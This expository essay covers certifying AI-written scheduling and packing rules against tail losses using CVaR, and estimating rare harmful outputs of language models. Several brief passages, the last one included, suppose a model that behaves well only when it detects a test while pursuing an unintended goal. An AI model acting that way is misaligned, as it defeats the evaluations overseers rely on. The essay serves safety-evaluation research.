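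One test used records of requests to language models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The rule must accept or reject each request as it arrives, without knowing how many more will come. The goal is to fill a batch of fixed size with the most valuable requests. The baseline is first come, first served. The language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote rules using two days of records, and the team tested them on five later days. Each row below except the last gives the average of five runs. Gains are percentages of the baseline's average value.

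| What the search optimised | Average gain | Streams worse than baseline | Average gain on worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean difference, with hard real streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| Mean score, with artificial hard streams (RAISE) | 35.5% | 7.4% | −8.6% |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 99th percentile of the difference | 8.7% | under 0.01% | 4.6% |
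| Mean of the worst 5% of differences (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% |
| Rule designed by people | 6.2% | none | 2.4% |

Optimising the mean produced more than twice TAILOR's average gain, but left one stream in 13 worse off than under first come, first served. The average gain also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points compared with 0.8 for TAILOR. Optimising the 95th percentile produced the same average gain as TAILOR but a smaller gain on the worst streams, because results beyond the cutoff did not affect the search objective.

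The rules optimised for the mean failed mostly on short streams because they rejected low-value requests to leave room for better ones. This works on a long stream, where enough good requests eventually arrive to fill the batch, but a short stream ends while much of the batch is still empty, and the rejected requests cannot be recalled. A rule has no information about whether its stream is long or short, and the gains on long streams outweigh the losses on short ones, so a search that optimises only the average will keep selecting rules that take this risk.

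Adding hard cases to the training data did not remove this incentive. The system in *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make such rules more robust. It searches for artificial inputs on which the current best rule does badly. In the Azure test, it changed request values but not stream lengths, so it could not create the short streams that caused the problem. Another version searched for difficult real streams of different lengths, but its rules failed even more often. Both versions ranked rules by their mean result, so a large gain on one stream could offset a loss on another. Liu and colleagues chose the mean because ranking by the worst result let single odd inputs dominate the search.

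TAILOR's rules limit how long they wait by tracking how many requests they have rejected and how much space is left. At some point, they stop rejecting the lowest-value requests. The human-designed rule from 2008 also limits rejections, but TAILOR's rules gained about twice as much on average.

TAILOR's protection of the worst 5% of cases did not always reduce its average performance. In a test on packing virtual machines into Azure's servers, its average gain was 14% larger than that of rules optimised for the mean. In another, on choosing server locations, its average gain was 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for the mean-optimised rules. Optimising the worst case on small problems, where a computer can find the optimum, was less successful. On one packing task, the resulting rules did worse than the baseline on 11% of larger workloads, compared with 0.08% for TAILOR's rules.

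*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) instead keeps several specialist rules, each suited to a different kind of problem. This is attractive when the program can recognise the kind of problem before it acts. It would be less useful for the Azure requests, because a short stream looks like the start of a long one.

### Certifying the worst 5%

TAILOR also tries to certify that a new rule improves on the baseline, without calculating the best possible result. Let H(I) be the baseline's cost on workload I, H′(I) the new rule's cost, and OPT(I) the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. A rule's gap is its cost minus OPT(I). On every workload,

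H′ − OPT = (H − OPT) + (H′ − H).

Take the 5% of workloads on which the new rule has the largest gaps. Over this set, the average of H − OPT cannot be more than its average over the baseline's own worst 5%. Likewise, the average of H′ − H cannot be more than the average of the worst 5% of differences. Therefore, with β = 0.95 throughout,

CVaR(H′ − OPT) ≤ CVaR(H − OPT) + CVaR(H′ − H).

If the baseline's tail gap is 20 and the CVaR of the differences is −3, the new rule's tail gap is at most 17. The engineer only has to measure the −3, by running both rules. A negative CVaR also means the new rule has a better average gap, since the mean of all the differences cannot be higher than the mean of the worst ones.

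Percentiles don't support this argument. Suppose the baseline's gap is 100 on 4% of workloads and 0 on the rest, and the new rule's gap is 100 larger than the baseline's on a different 4% and the same on the rest. The baseline's gap and the increase each have a 95th percentile of 0. But the new rule's gap is 100 on 8% of workloads, so its 95th percentile is 100.

The inequality holds for the whole distribution of workloads, while the engineer has only a sample. Karimi and colleagues test each finished rule on about 28,000 new workloads. At 99% confidence, the position of any percentile in such a sample may be off by up to √(ln 100 / (2 × 28,000)), or about 0.9 percentage points. The worst 0.9% of workloads may therefore be missing from the sample. For that share, the certificate assumes the largest loss that the new rule could ever make relative to the baseline, M. Since 0.9 is about 18%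 of 5, the upper limit on the CVaR is roughly

0.82 × (mean of the worst observed differences) + 0.18 × M.

The team certifies a rule only if this limit is negative, so M must be less than about four and a half times the observed improvement. The statistical certificate also depends on a proof that M is a valid worst-case bound, because no sample can show how bad an unseen workload might be.

M is easier to prove for some programs than for others. The Azure admission rules use a few quantities, such as the remaining space and the number of rejections, so a computer can check every possible stream and find the largest loss. The certified improvement on the worst 5% was then 2.8% to 4.2%, compared with the 6.0% observed. A program that sees the whole problem in advance can also calculate the baseline's solution and return whichever is better, which makes M zero, much as Sha's checker guaranteed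 a sorted list. Two of the server-placement programs lacked this check. Their M was so large that the upper limit for at least one was a loss of 372% of the baseline's average cost, although both had done better than the baseline in the sample.

Across seven problems with five runs each, TAILOR certified 24 of 35 runs at 99% confidence. It certified all five runs on admission, on packing Azure's virtual machines and on one of two artificial packing problems. It certified four on routing network traffic, three on server placement, two on matching and none on the other artificial packing problem, where requests arrive one at a time. For the five Azure packing runs, the team tested every workload in a finite set, so those results are exact for that set. The 99% applies to each rule separately, so among the 30 rules tested on samples, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high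 as 26% if errors were independent.

An eighth problem was excluded before the search began because its baseline was already optimal on about 35% of workloads. No rule the language model wrote could beat the baseline on those workloads, so the worst 5% of differences could not be negative.

A failed certificate doesn't show that a rule is bad, and a successful one may greatly understate the gain. On 28,000 small server-placement problems that a computer could solve exactly, the baseline's tail gap was 2,173. The measured differences guaranteed reductions of only 6 to 28, depending on the run, but the actual reductions were 1,685 to 2,157. The bound is loose because the workloads where the new rule does worst relative to the baseline are usually not the ones where the baseline's gap is largest.

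The certificate also covers only the quantity that the engineer measured. Many of the server-placement programs ran longer on new workloads than the team allowed, even though the system had rejected slow programs during the search.

### Classifiers that withstand most changes

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar compromise to image classifiers, requiring a classifier to be right under most small changes to an image instead of all of them. The classifier may fail on up to a share ρ of random changes. Setting ρ to zero comes close to the usual worst-case requirement, and raising it moves the requirement towards average performance. The training method concentrates on the worst share of randomly chosen changes, as CVaR does, and takes considerably less computing than adversarial training.

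In the task that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, an attacker who shifts all 900 weak features by 0.2 defeats a classifier that averages them. Random shifts of up to 0.2 mostly cancel out. If they are uniform and independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2/(√3 × √900), or about 0.004, far below the signal of 0.1. The classifier therefore stays about 99.9% accurate under almost all random changes, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Robey (2024) reports a more general version of this result in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. In the high-dimensional problems analysed there, probabilistically robust classifiers can match the best ordinary accuracy without more data than ordinary training needs.

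This standard suits a camera with random sensor noise, but not a system that someone has reason to attack, because the attacker can search for the few changes that the standard doesn't cover. The guarantee also depends on how the engineer draws the random changes, and these may not resemble real disturbances such as fog, which alters many pixels together.

### Estimating very rare outputs of language models

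For failures as rare as one in a billion, the rule of three requires 3 billion outputs without a failure, so researchers look for ways to learn more from each sample. Wu and Hilton tested such methods on models with one to four layers. The methods estimated the probabilities of single words or parts of words, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type, while the estimation methods could use only 65,536. Even these measurements are uncertain at the rare end, since an output with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

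The most successful methods used importance sampling, which samples from a changed distribution where the failure is common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of x and q(x) is the changed one, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, and the changed distribution makes it happen half the time. If the change multiplies the probability of every form of the failure by the same factor, each failure counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Half the samples are failures, so the average over all samples is 0.0001, the correct value.

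Importance sampling can miss a failure that is hard to find. If a model can fail in two ways, each with probability one in 20,000, and the changed distribution produces only one of them in practice, the estimate will be half the true value, and the mistake won't be visible in the sample. Wu and Hilton's alternative, extrapolating from the model's internal values, doesn't need an example of the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the probability of that code.

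Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how the risk grows as a model receives more queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If P is the highest probability expected among n queries, −ln P tends to fall as a power of n. Plotting −ln P against n on logarithmic axes therefore gives a roughly straight line, which they extend to predict P for larger numbers of queries.

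Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 163,000 chance of producing a given behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 8,100 chance. Then −ln P, where P is this probability, has fallen by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have about a one in 160 chance. Testers would probably never see the behaviour, but it could then appear regularly once the system is in use.

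When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for misuse forecasts, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. They tested it on at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Each forecast also relied on the ten riskiest queries in the test set, so an unusual test set could distort the forecast.

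Testing a model once on each query can greatly understate the risk of harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test of five models on 313 harmful requests, written without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The paper also shows that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

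Newer methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's weights until the failure becomes common, then use the adjusted model for importance sampling. The adjustment doesn't need examples of the failure, but it does need a score that indicates when the model is getting closer to one. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the tests easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, including the computing used for the adjustment. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16. The larger of their two models has 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2's trillion.

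Other methods divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one output in ten reaches a first warning sign, and one in ten of those reaches a second, six such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. The program can then concentrate its samples on the outputs that have reached the most warning signs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to partly written answers. It uses the model's internal values to judge which answers are heading towards failure, and needs no second model.

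The best estimator also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a new method based on such steps usually did best when the two counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it.

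### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

A measured failure rate still gives a bound when conditions change mildly. If no input becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. For example, if no input becomes more than 100 times as common, a rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000.

TAILOR's certificate has a similar margin. If the mix of workloads changes but none becomes more than 20 times as common, the worst possible new mix for the new rule consists entirely of the old worst 5%. The certificate shows that the new rule beats the baseline on average even there, so the average improvement holds under any such change. The improvement in the tail gap may not hold, and Karimi and colleagues advise certifying a rule again whenever the distribution changes.

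This margin doesn't cover inputs absent from the test distribution. The Azure test used data from after the training period, but only five days of it, so it gives little evidence about traffic a year later. Liu and colleagues show that rules can do badly on unfamiliar inputs. They tested AI-written rules for packing items into bins on five new distributions of item sizes. In tests with 5,000 items, the rules from five earlier systems all wasted less space than best-fit, a classical rule, on one distribution. On another, where all sizes were equally likely, they wasted 2.3% to 5.5%, compared with 1.7% for best-fit. RAISE's best setting wasted slightly less than best-fit on average over the five distributions, but its other settings ranged from about equal to best-fit to almost 50% worse.

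A measured failure rate no longer holds when an attacker chooses the inputs. TAILOR's admission rules do worse than the baseline on fewer than one stream in 10,000, but someone who finds such a stream can send it every time. Only M, the proved limit on the loss, still applies. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

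The model itself might also behave well only when it detects signs of being tested, a possibility Wu and Hilton discuss. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every input it might meet in use a nonzero probability. Harmful inputs might then be far rarer than one in a billion, and these methods have not reliably estimated probabilities that small.

### Evidence that could stand in for a proof

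For a scheduler or a packing rule, measured failure rates could be good enough evidence with today's methods. The company would first decide what failure rate it can tolerate, since that determines how many trials it needs. It would then freeze the program and run it alongside the baseline on a full year of live traffic, including holidays and outages, without letting it make real decisions. It would also need a proved limit on the loss from a single workload, or a fallback that provides one, and would have to repeat the test whenever the traffic changed. If customers could gain by choosing their requests to exploit the rule, even a year without failures would not be enough.

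Researchers could test the estimates for language models by counting errors after release. Suppose a developer estimates that a model will make a certain mild error once in 100 million answers and publishes that figure. Ten billion answers should then contain about 100 such errors. If counts were close to the estimates for many kinds of error and several generations of models, that would be good evidence that the methods work at that scale. A count of several thousand would suggest that the estimate had missed some of the ways the model can fail.

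Nobody can check estimates of irreversible failures this way, because even one failure would be too many. A developer would have to rely on the method's record with milder errors, and would need some reason to believe that severe errors arise in the same way. That belief would be wrong if the model pursued an unintended goal and behaved well whenever it detected a test.
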